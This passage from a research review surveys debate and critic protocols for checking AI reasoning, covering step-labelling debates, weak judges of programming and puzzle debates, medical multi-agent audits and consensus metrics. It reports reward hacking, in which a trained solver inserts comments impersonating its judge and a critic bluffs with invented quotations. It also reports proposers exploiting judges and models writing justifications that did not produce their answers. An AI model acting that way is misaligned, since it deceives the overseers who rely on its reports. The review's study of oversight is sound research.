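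Even the strictest formal checkers are limited by how a model's steps are translated into formal statements. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that software such as Lean confirms the proof of each statement, but the model still writes the statements and chooses which cases they cover. In the shop problem, a solver will confirm that 40 dollars less 15 percent is 34, but it can reject B's solution only if the formulas also state that the tax applies to the discounted price.

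### Using debate to label steps

In *Debate4MATH*, Zhang and Xiong (2025) used adversarial debate to check individual steps. One copy of Qwen2.5-14B argues that a step is correct or useful, and another argues that it is wrong or unhelpful. After two rounds, the weaker Llama-3-8B picks a winner and states its confidence, which becomes the step's label. They labeled 46,290 steps this way and used them to train a reward model that also uses debate.

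The labels are hard to interpret because the steps came from the official solutions to two sets of math problems, so nearly all should be correct. A step that loses its debate may be unnecessary rather than wrong, or the judge may have made a mistake.

The reward model's results are also mixed. The table shows how a Llama-3-8B model scored on 500 competition problems when different reward models either checked its solutions or guided its training:

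| Reward model | As a checker | After training with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | – |
| Trained on final answers | 27.4% | 28.0% |
| Trained on step labels | 30.6% | 35.4% |
| Math-Shepherd, with labels from sampled continuations | 31.9% | 42.9% |
| Debate4MATH | 25.8% | 45.1% |

The debate model was the weakest checker but the most useful for training. A reward can improve training without reliably showing which individual steps are correct, for example by favoring clear and useful ones. A protocol that has to choose between solutions depends on the ability measured in the first column, where debate added less than two points.

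### What a panel of copies can add

If a model misses a faulty step, other copies of the model may miss it too. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tests this on a task similar to step checking, deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat act as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. They judge the claim separately, read one another's arguments and judge again. A fixed rule then combines their verdicts, usually by majority.

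Across six datasets, the panel ranged from 8.5 points more accurate than a single GPT-5 mini to 4.4 points less accurate. This comparison can't isolate the effect of debate because the models differ, so evidence from within the panel is more useful. Most second-round arguments were very close in meaning to what the agents had already said. The advocate's and expert's errors were strongly correlated on every dataset (0.67 to 0.93). The skeptic was more independent on some datasets, but the other two could outvote it.

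Ji then rewrote the agents' instructions in seven ways. The best version raised accuracy on 120 test claims from 53.3 to 59.2 percent. With it, the panel correctly judged seven claims that it had previously declined to decide. The panel got the same 49 claims wrong under every set of instructions, including the originals. It rejected 40 of these even though the evidence supported them.

A panel can still help. On one dataset, agents that saw the previous round were right 83.6 percent of the time, versus 78.8 percent for those that did not. An agent may point out a detail another missed, or move a panel that is too strict or too lenient towards a better threshold. But copies of the same model reading the same text have no new facts to share, so a panel checking steps would gain more from a different model, another source or a calculation.

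The same study gives a reason to check claims one at a time. Ji joined single claims into groups of four that counted as supported only if all four claims were. The panel had accepted 79.5 percent of supported single claims, so four independent checks would accept about 40 percent of supported groups. The panel accepted only 3.8 percent of them when it judged each group as a whole. The way Ji combined the claims and their evidence may account for part of this drop, but the drop is far larger than false alarms on single claims would explain.

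### When the written steps did not produce the answer

A language model can reach an answer in one way and write down a different justification. Even a perfect check of the written steps may therefore miss the reasoning that produced the answer.

Results from Hu and colleagues show that a model can get better answers without writing steps that pass an audit. On a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B wrote no reasoning steps and was still right 87.7 percent of the time. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on records of LogicTrack's corrections. Without a solver, the fine-tuned model was right 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 56.8 percent for the original model with LogicTrack's help. Yet more of the fine-tuned model's steps failed the solver's check on seven of the eight benchmarks. Neither result proves that a particular explanation was false.

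For many purposes this doesn't matter. A judge who only needs the answer can ignore how the debater found it, because a valid argument from true premises, such as a mathematical proof, supports its conclusion however the debater reached that conclusion. If A guessed 33 dollars and worked out the four lines afterwards, the lines still show that the buyer pays 33.

This reply depends on the checker catching every bad step. A model that starts from a wrong answer and looks for a justification can keep trying until one passes. If a checker catches a bad step 79 percent of the time, as GPT-5 did on Hard2Verify, and its misses are independent, the model has about an even chance of getting a bad argument through in three attempts. Systems that let a model rewrite rejected steps allow these repeated attempts even without any intent to deceive.

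The reply also fails when people want to know about the model and not just the answer. A company that fears sabotage by its research agent needs to know what the agent will do next. A sound proof shows that one result is correct, but not why the agent produced it or whether the agent would be as careful with a result that nobody checks.

An audit can also reject a right answer because its explanation is poor. For example, A might know from experience that the price is 33 dollars but write a confused justification.

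Arguments from evidence are harder to check, because every step can be true while the whole is misleading. A model that starts from the conclusion that caffeine helps students learn could cite ten sound studies and omit twenty that found no effect. A checker that reads only the written steps would find no error. In adversarial debate, the other side has an incentive to bring up the missing studies, if it knows about them.

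## Experiments in which a weaker judge decides the debate

The judge of an adversarial debate may be unable to solve the problem alone. An objection to one step could still help, because the judge may be able to check it. Tracing one input through a program, for example, takes less skill than writing the program. But a judge that believes a good critic without checking also becomes more accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judge checked anything. A judge that doesn't check won't notice when the critic is wrong.

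### Hidden texts and visible problems

Early experiments with language models gave conflicting results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about passages that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, the usual baseline, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where the judge hears only from the model whose answer is being judged.

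Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), added math, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question without help. Elasky and colleagues note that the gains on reading tasks also shrink when the judge can see the passage. So part of the original benefit probably came from debaters quoting the right sentences. When the judge has all the information, a critic can help only by improving the judge's reasoning.

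### What one critical speech adds

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case with a fairer baseline called open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the answer it actually gave. Consultants in some earlier experiments had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

The judge labeled each answer right or wrong under four conditions. It saw the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's speeches in its defense (consultancy), the answer with the critic's opening statement, or a full debate. The third condition isolates the critic's first speech from the rebuttals. The tasks were nearly 1,000 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests or the exact target grid showed which answers were right. The table gives the share of correct verdicts:

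| Debater / judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% |

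Elasky and colleagues report their main results as macro-F1, the average of the judge's separate scores on right and wrong answers, so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 15.7 and 14.0 points for the first three pairings. The differences for the other two, +1.4 and −0.2 points, could be due to chance.

Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. With debate instead of consultancy, the share of cases in which the judge approved a wrong answer fell from 18.3 to 8.3 percent for the Gemini pairing, from 27.7 to 18.5 percent for Opus, and from 16.0 to 8.7 percent for the larger Qwen pairing. The rate at which the judge rejected correct answers barely changed.

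Almost all of this comes from the critic's opening speech. In the three successful pairings, adding the rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged. Adding a second advocate did not help the way a critic did. When a second consultant independently solved the programming problems and defended its own answer, macro-F1 did not clearly improve for the larger Qwen pairing and fell for the smaller one.

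### Whether judges checked the criticism

One debate was about a program that had to build a tree with a given number of nodes, *n*, and a given sum of subtree sizes. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only sums smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic objected to the step that checked the sum and gave the correct minimum, the judge derived the minimum again and designed its own test, three nodes with a sum of three. It found that no such tree exists and rejected the program.

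In a debate between gpt-oss models, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote a table that listed a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and approved the program with 99 percent confidence without tracing the error.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge tests what the critic says instead of summarizing it. To measure the second condition, they had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge did its own checking. The last column covers only verdicts that were correct:

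| Debater / judge | Judge alone right | Critic right | Judge right after critic's opening | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 91% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 80% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 89% | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 82% | 82% → 31% |
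| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 77% | 67% → 53% |

In every pairing, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic. A judge that copied the critic's verdict without reading the argument would score the same. The evidence that the successful judges did more than copy therefore comes only from the transcript reviews, and no human has checked a sample of the reviewer's labels. Small labeling errors can't explain the gap between 98 and 31 percent, but the exact rates are uncertain.

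In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. A judge has little to gain from the verdict of a critic about as good as itself, however carefully it reads, so these results can't show that checking less caused the failure. Showing that would take a pairing in which the critic is clearly better and the judge still only summarizes.

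The evidence for the first condition is better, because Elasky and colleagues varied it while keeping the debates fixed. They had Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, judge the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 under debate. The critic contributed less because the new judge could find most of the errors itself.

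They also changed how strongly the prompt emphasized checking. Under the original prompt, the judge had to trace through an example, distrust the proposer's defense, give a concrete failing input before rejecting, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Removing all four instructions raised the smaller Qwen3.5 judge's macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The original instructions seem to have led the judge to invent faults. In one debate, it rejected a correct program that both debaters had approved, citing a bug that the preceding line of code prevented. But the shorter prompt lowered scores for gpt-oss-20B, partly because it gave more of its verdicts in a format that software could not read.

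*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a different problem in math. In pilot debates, models often reached right answers through illogical steps, even on olympiad problems released within the previous few months. One solution depended entirely on a claim about which sequence maximizes a ratio. The critic accepted the claim without proof and went on to the arithmetic, and the final answer was right. A critic that exposed the gap would have been correct about the reasoning but might have persuaded the judge to reject a right answer. Elasky and colleagues now favor grading math with a rubric whose items are separate claims that a judge can check.

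### When the proposer learns what the judge likes

Training a proposer on a judge's verdicts rewards it for finding answers that the judge wrongly accepts. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated this pressure without training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then gave a one-word verdict, and the probability it assigned to "yes" was the proposer's score.

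Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), the one with rank $r$ survives with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and $n=10$, the solution the judge scores highest is selected 18 percent of the time, and one of its top five is selected 65 percent of the time. A larger $n$ represents a proposer better adapted to the judge. The same method can imitate a trained critic by favoring the critiques that lower a solution's score the most.

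The main experiments used 28 questions on which Sonnet was usually wrong. Without a critic, stronger selection produced programming solutions and proofs in the formal language Lean that the judge rated higher but that were correct less often. Adding a critic countered this effect on both. A rebuttal further raised accuracy on programming problems and on puzzles from the first ARC-AGI set, but lowered it on Lean proofs. Giving the proposer as much extra thinking text as the longest debates used worked less well than debate on programming problems and puzzles, but better on Lean proofs. Extra rounds can therefore help against a proposer that exploits the judge, but they did not do so on every task.

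Optimizing the critic as well, to imitate two debaters training against each other, made no detectable difference on average. But the comparison had too few questions to detect small effects, and the ordinary critic was already a strong baseline because each solution's score was averaged over all 50 of its critiques. A follow-up analysis in the post's discussion found that this averaging helped a lot, while choosing the harshest critique added little in most settings. A debate with only one critique would not benefit from averaging.

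Optimized critiques did help on half of the ten programming questions, usually by providing a numerical counterexample, which can require little checking. One program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a set of branches. The formula fit the sample in the problem statement but was wrong in general. A weak critique gave the answer for two branches of length one as 6 and acknowledged that this matched the formula. The judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being right. A stronger critique gave the answer for the same case as 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

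The true value is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other, so both critiques contain an arithmetic mistake. The judge reached the right verdict on the program by accepting a false step from the critic. A judge limited to one word has no room to redo the calculation. However, letting the judge reason first changed the programming results little, except that it improved the judge's performance when there was no critic.

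Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the debaters with reinforcement learning on contest-style math. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the judge, and a stronger Gemini model was both solver and critic. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and fell much less afterward. A solver trained on the known answers reached 77.3 percent.

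They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, often inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply had made no difference. This suggests that rebuttals help most when the judge can't check an objection alone, which would fit with Elasky and colleagues finding no benefit in their experiments.

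The critic in this training did not reliably find bad steps. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. The rules also made finding a bad step less useful, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who sees a flaw in the solution may still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is wrong.

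Kenton and colleagues also tried to make steps easier to check by requiring the solver to write short, numbered steps, in a version without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the math. Since the judge still ruled only on the final answer, this result is weak evidence against having the judge check each step.

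### People and models as judges of factual debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The experiments included 507 people across all conditions, and about half began with a correct general belief about the topic.

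| Judge and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. But human judges in the debate group started below 50 percent, so some of their gain may only be a return to chance level. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could also be due to chance. A separate group that watched debates before discussing them improved from 52.0 to 63.0 percent. This makes a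 real benefit more plausible, although the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The title's contrast between people and models is also less sharp than it sounds. Most of the models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy, and all but Gemma ended up much more accurate than the human judges. Carro and colleagues tried to give debate more errors to correct by instructing models to hold false beliefs. Under these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. A model that keeps its assigned belief may be following the prompt, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it weighs arguments.

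The debates depended on facts, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks involve little multi-step reasoning. A person who learns from a debate that a supersonic airliner once carried passengers gains a missing fact, much like the judges in the hidden-passage debates. The experiment is useful evidence on whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but weak evidence on whether a judge can check an inference.

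### The missing comparison

None of these studies had the same judge decide the same debates while varying only how closely it checked individual steps. Elasky and colleagues came closest by changing the judge's instructions for checking while keeping the transcripts the same, but they removed four instructions at once, one of which told the judge which way to lean. Kenton and colleagues tried numbered steps, but these changed how the solver wrote. The other experiments give only indirect evidence, because they varied what information the judge had, how many speeches it read, or how strongly the debaters were optimized. None narrowed the dispute to one claim, as the 2020 debates between people did.

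A direct comparison would keep the solutions and critiques fixed and change only the judge's task. In the shop problem, suppose the proposer answers 34 dollars and the critic objects that the tax applies to the sale price.

| Condition | What the judge reads | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The problem, "34," and the fact that the critic disagrees | Whether 34 is right |
| Disputed step | The tax step, its premises, and both sides' arguments about it | Whether the step is valid |
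| Every step | The whole solution and the critique | Whether each step is valid |
| Ordinary debate | The whole transcript | Whether 34 is right |

The answer condition would show how well a judge does by trusting the critic's verdict. If the judge did no better in the ordinary debate, the critic's arguments would have added nothing beyond that verdict. All conditions would need the same judge model and computing budget, so the answer-level judge should get several votes if a full audit takes several times as much text.

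The solutions would need known answers and expert labels for each step. They should include right answers with bad steps, since the conditions can produce different verdicts on those even when every judge performs perfectly. Some critiques should be wrong, to test whether the judge overrules them. Some should approve a wrong answer, to test for false consensus when there is no disputed step.

In the disputed-step condition, the experimenters should record separately whether the critic chose a faulty step and whether the judge recognized the fault. If the critic picks a faulty step in 70 percent of bad solutions and the judge recognizes 80 percent of those faults, the protocol catches 56 percent of bad solutions. Without separate records, a developer who sees a low catch rate might replace the judge when the critic was the problem.

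The experiment would also have to be fairly large. If judges in two conditions wrongly accept flawed solutions at rates five percentage points apart, and reach different verdicts on 15 percent of those solutions, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require about 470 flawed solutions, far more than a set of 120 puzzles can supply. The answer condition could be run first and would cost little, because Elasky and colleagues released their stored debates with their code. Someone could give the same judges only the proposer's answers and the critic's verdicts, and compare the results with those from the full transcripts.

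## Audits of transcripts: agreement on answers without shared reasons

A debate transcript may show whether the agents checked anything before settling on an answer, but someone has to decide what counts as a fault and then label thousands of exchanges. A language model or another program usually does most of the labeling, so the results depend on how closely its labels match human labels.

### Faults in medical consultations

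In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined six cooperative systems that imitate a consultation among doctors. One is RECONCILE, the confidence-weighted debate of Chen and colleagues. Several others give agents specialist roles, such as radiologist, and have a coordinator merge their opinions. The first version of the paper, *MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, October 2025), covered 3,600 cases, and the revised version covers 14,400.

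To draw up a list of faults, GPT-5.2 read 720 of 3,600 transcripts and described what went wrong in each. Two clinical experts merged its descriptions into ten types of fault. Two experts then labeled another 360 transcripts independently and found no fault outside the list. Their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash then looked for the ten faults at fixed points in the 14,400 new cases, without affecting the discussions. These are eight of the ten rates:

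| Fault | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats earlier views without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent fails to use the specialist knowledge its role calls for | 42.7% |
| The decision relies on an agent's role or style instead of the case facts | 28.8% |
| The decision changes between rounds without new information | 18.5% |
| An agent reports a finding that is not in the text or image | 16.6% |
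| Agents leave contradictory claims unresolved | 9.3% |
| The decision ignores contradictions among the agents' reasons | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. Later agents built on that mistake, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer. A check of the first agent's answer would have found nothing wrong. In another case, three specialists chose the same option but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The coordinator described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

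The highest and lowest rates in the table are easy to misread. A case counts as faulty if the fault appears at any audited step. Agents repeated earlier views at 86.9 percent of the steps audited for this fault, so two independent steps per case would be enough to produce a rate of 98 percent. The lowest rate, 5.1 percent for overridden minorities, includes cases in which no minority was right, so it does not show how often a correct minority lost. In Hu's experiments, which counted only groups with a correct minority, that minority usually lost.

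Reliance on roles rose from 35.3 percent at the first merging of opinions to 68.8 percent at the third. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the bias strengthens over the rounds. But some of the systems stop once the agents agree, so the third round contains mostly disputed cases, which may have been more prone to the bias from the start.

Clinicians also checked 400 of the auditor's decisions, 200 that reported a fault and 200 that found none. Three clinicians judged each decision, and the majority confirmed 152 of the reported faults and 194 of the decisions that found none, so about one reported fault in four was a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues say that the auditor catches 96.5 percent of faults, but that figure depends on a sample in which half the decisions reported one. If the auditor reports a fault at 50 of 1,000 steps, the same error rates imply that it finds 38 real faults and misses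 about 28. Rates for rare faults are therefore rough. The auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, also wrote a quarter of the transcripts it audited, and a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

### Fewer contradictions and less similar reasoning

Agents can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat, each with a different account of how the drug works. At most one account can be right, but a vote on the answer counts all three agents as agreeing.

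To measure this, Wang and Yang compare only the agents that chose the majority answer. A program splits each response into steps. It then compares step $k$ of one response with every step $l$ of the other and keeps the best match:

$$m(k)=\max_l s(k,l)$$

The score $s(k,l)$ is −1 if a language model gives more than a 70 percent probability that the two steps contradict each other. Otherwise it is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The alignment score is the average of the best-match scores in both directions and over all pairs of agents, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Wang and Yang also report its two components separately, similarity alone and the contradiction rate, which is the share of best-matched steps that the model marks as contradictory.

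They tested three copies of Qwen2.5-72B on 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and 499 from MedThink-Bench, which has more answer options per question. Standard debate consisted of one exchange in the style of Du and colleagues. The grounded version is the paper's proposed remedy.

| | MedQA: similarity | MedQA: contradictions | MedThink: similarity | MedThink: contradictions |
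|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before standard debate | 0.801 | 10.4% | 0.801 | 14.4% |
| After standard debate | 0.787 | 3.5% | 0.769 | 5.4% |
| Before grounded debate | 0.835 | 11.7% | 0.836 | 13.7% |
| After grounded debate | 0.912 | 9.8% | 0.914 | 12.7% |

After standard debate, the responses contradicted one another less but were also less similar. This can happen when agents delete disputed claims without replacing them. Suppose two agents both say the shop's customer pays 33 dollars. The first works out a tax of 3 dollars, while the second gets 4 and then makes another mistake that cancels the error. After reading the first agent's solution, the second writes only that the total is 33. This removes the contradiction, but also the steps that could have matched the first agent's working.

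Agents may have written less because of the wording of the prompts rather than the debate. In the first round, the request for an answer included an instruction to think step by step. In the second round of standard debate, the request included only instructions to use the other responses and give an answer, although a general instruction to reason in steps remained in place.

The share of questions without a majority is also puzzling. On MedQA it rose from 0.4 percent before standard debate to 15.2 percent after it, whereas most experiments find that debate removes disagreement. Reported accuracy after debate was 84.2 percent, or 421 of 500 questions, yet only 424 had a majority. Either nearly every majority was right, which is implausible when accuracy without debate was 83.8 percent, or the accuracy calculation used a different rule for the other questions. Some agents may have given a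 clear answer in a reply that the software could not use.

Wang and Yang could not score these missing questions, which affects the contradiction rate. If all of them had the worst possible score, contradictions would be more common after standard debate than among agents that never debated. The alignment score would still be lower under the same assumption, but the difference in alignment between standard debate and independent answers was too small to distinguish from chance on MedQA. The difference was clearer on MedThink-Bench, especially in a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B.

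Human ratings support the measures only weakly. Three medically trained annotators rated how well the reasoning matched in 50 pairs of responses. They never differed by more than one point on a five-point scale, but their average ratings correlated at only 0.26 with the alignment score and 0.31 with similarity. The correlation with the contradiction rate was 0.14, but it should be negative if the rate measures contradiction well. Wang and Yang attribute the weak correlations to the narrow range of scores in the sample. In another test, though, pairs of agents with different final answers still got alignment scores between 0.83 and 0.95, so the score may partly reflect a shared topic and vocabulary.

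### Making agents name facts and take stances

The remedy, called the Grounded Debate Protocol, changes only the prompts. Each agent must divide its reasoning into specific claims and support each one with a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the second round, it must also agree with, disagree with or extend particular claims by the other agents. It must support any disagreement with a named fact, and it may not change its answer just because the others disagree.

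Compared with standard debate, this raised the alignment score by 1.43 standard deviations on MedQA and 1.62 on MedThink-Bench with Qwen, and by 1.99 on MedThink-Bench with Llama. These are very large effects by the usual conventions, partly because the scores vary so little. On MedQA, the score rose from 0.892 to 0.952. With Qwen, the share of questions without a majority fell to 0.4 percent on both tests.

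Some of the gain may come from agents repeating one another, since an agent that must take a stance on a claim will usually restate it closely. Wang and Yang removed the labels "claim," "ground" and "stance" from the text, which reduced the effect by only 6 to 10 percent, but the restated claims remained. A comparison of the reasoning as a whole by GPT-4o provides better evidence. Across 50 pairs of responses, GPT-4o rated grounded debates 4.86 out of 5 for alignment and standard debates 4.50.

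Agents who shared more of their reasons did not give more correct answers:

| | Independent vote | Standard debate | Grounded debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen | 83.8% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| MedThink-Bench, Qwen | 41.5% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| MedThink-Bench, Llama | 49.0% | 47.0% | 43.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but grounded debate had the lowest accuracy in all three tests. It made agents agree more often without making the agreed answers more reliable, and it produced more false consensus on MedThink-Bench. With Qwen, grounded debate left 304 of the 499 questions wrong or undecided. Only two had no majority, so at least 302 ended with a wrong majority, compared with between 221 and 292 under standard debate.

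The shop problem shows why alignment cannot be used as a measure of correctness. Agents B and C both add the percentages and answer 34. Their steps match, so their alignment score would be close to the maximum. Agent A is right but would not affect the score, which includes only the majority.

MedThink-Bench also lists the reasoning steps that experts consider important. After grounded debate, the agents' responses covered 85.6 percent of these steps, compared with 80.2 percent after standard debate. But independent agents covered 88.8 percent, and agents using the grounded format covered 88.2 percent before they debated. The protocol seems to limit how much useful reasoning agents lose during debate, but it doesn't add any by this measure.

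Naming facts makes conflicts easier to see. Wang and Yang used fixed rules to classify the 50 correct answers with the lowest alignment on each test. Contradictory premises were the main problem in two MedQA cases and one MedThink-Bench case under standard debate, compared with 12 and 15 under grounded debate. In one grounded debate, two agents wrote that resistance in the blood vessels falls after severe blood loss, when it actually rises. They corrected themselves and chose the right treatment. A disputed-step check needs explicit claims like these, but the Grounded Debate Protocol ends in a vote, and nobody rules on the conflict.

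### Different reasons for the same verdict

Wang and Yang count agreement through different but compatible reasoning as a severe failure. That is questionable, because reaching the same answer by two independent methods can confirm it, and DynaDebate deliberately assigns its agents different methods.

A study of content moderation offers some support for this view. In *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, a 2026 workshop presentation, Wawer and Chudziak had five copies of DeepSeek-V3 decide whether to keep or remove 600 social media comments. Each copy emphasized a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The agents decided independently and did not debate. A program sorted the comments by whether the agents' reasons were similar and whether their verdicts agreed. Wawer and Chudziak then compared the groups by how much human annotators had disagreed about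 each comment, measured by the spread of their ratings.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, repeated the test with GPT-5.4 Nano on 1,000 comments, counting four matching verdicts out of five as agreement:

| Agents' verdicts and reasons | Human disagreement, 600 comments | Human disagreement, 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, different reasons | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Same verdict, similar reasons | 0.67 | 0.59 |
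| Different verdicts, different reasons | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Different verdicts, similar reasons | 0.81 | 0.81 |

People disagreed least when the agents reached the same verdict for different reasons. The comparison with similar reasons is uncertain, since the agents gave similar reasons for the same verdict on only 23 comments in the first test and 41 in the second. But the order was the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M3. The program measured how similar the reasons were in wording and topic, so "different reasons" may sometimes mean that the agents noticed different details of an easy case.

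In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), the same researchers argue that a system should not force agreement when the dispute is about values. If agents describe a comment the same way but give different weight to safety and free speech, another round of debate may only hide the conflict. They would send such cases to a person, and look for more context when both reasons and verdicts differ. In the first test, human disagreement did not differ statistically significantly between these two groups of cases.

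The larger test compared ways of finding the quarter of comments on which annotators disagreed most. Given one of these comments and one from the rest, the four-way sorting ranked the two correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a measure based only on the agents' votes, so the reasons added some information. But annotators can disagree because of missing context or careless ratings as well as values. The result also may not carry over to questions with a right answer.

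### Debates without a known right answer

Even without an answer key, an audit can check whether the participants responded to one another's points. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) did this for debates about city planning and politics. Agents played stakeholders or political figures and stated a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in each of up to five rounds.

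Their measure of engagement is the average change in position, weighted by the quality of the reasons:

$$\frac{1}{A(T-1)}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,\bigl|x_a^t-x_a^{t-1}\bigr|$$

In a debate with $A$ agents and $T$ rounds, agent $a$ holds position $x_a^t$ in round $t$, and a language model gives the agent's reasons a score $q_a^t$ from 0 to 1. Three other measures track whether agents move towards the rest of the group, whether one agent causes most of the movement, and whether disagreement shrinks gradually. The last measure falls to about zero if all the convergence happens in a single round, as nearly all of it did in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*.

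The measures responded as intended when Pitre and colleagues told agents to misbehave. For example, stubborn agents reduced engagement by 81 percent, while a dominant agent mainly affected the measure of influence. Human annotators then compared 60 pairs of debates on each subject, with three judging each pair. The average of the four measures matched the annotators' majority choice 70 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the subject and model. An overall score from a language model matched it 56 to 63 percent of the time, and whether the agents reached consensus predicted it little better than chance.

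The annotators were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which favored the new measures. The agreement shows that the formulas capture roughly what people mean by these words, but not that debates with high scores reach better decisions.

Pitre and colleagues tested that on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro that do have right answers. The average of the four measures correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the language model's overall score. When the first majority was wrong, debates that scored high on the measures ended with the right answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those that scored low.

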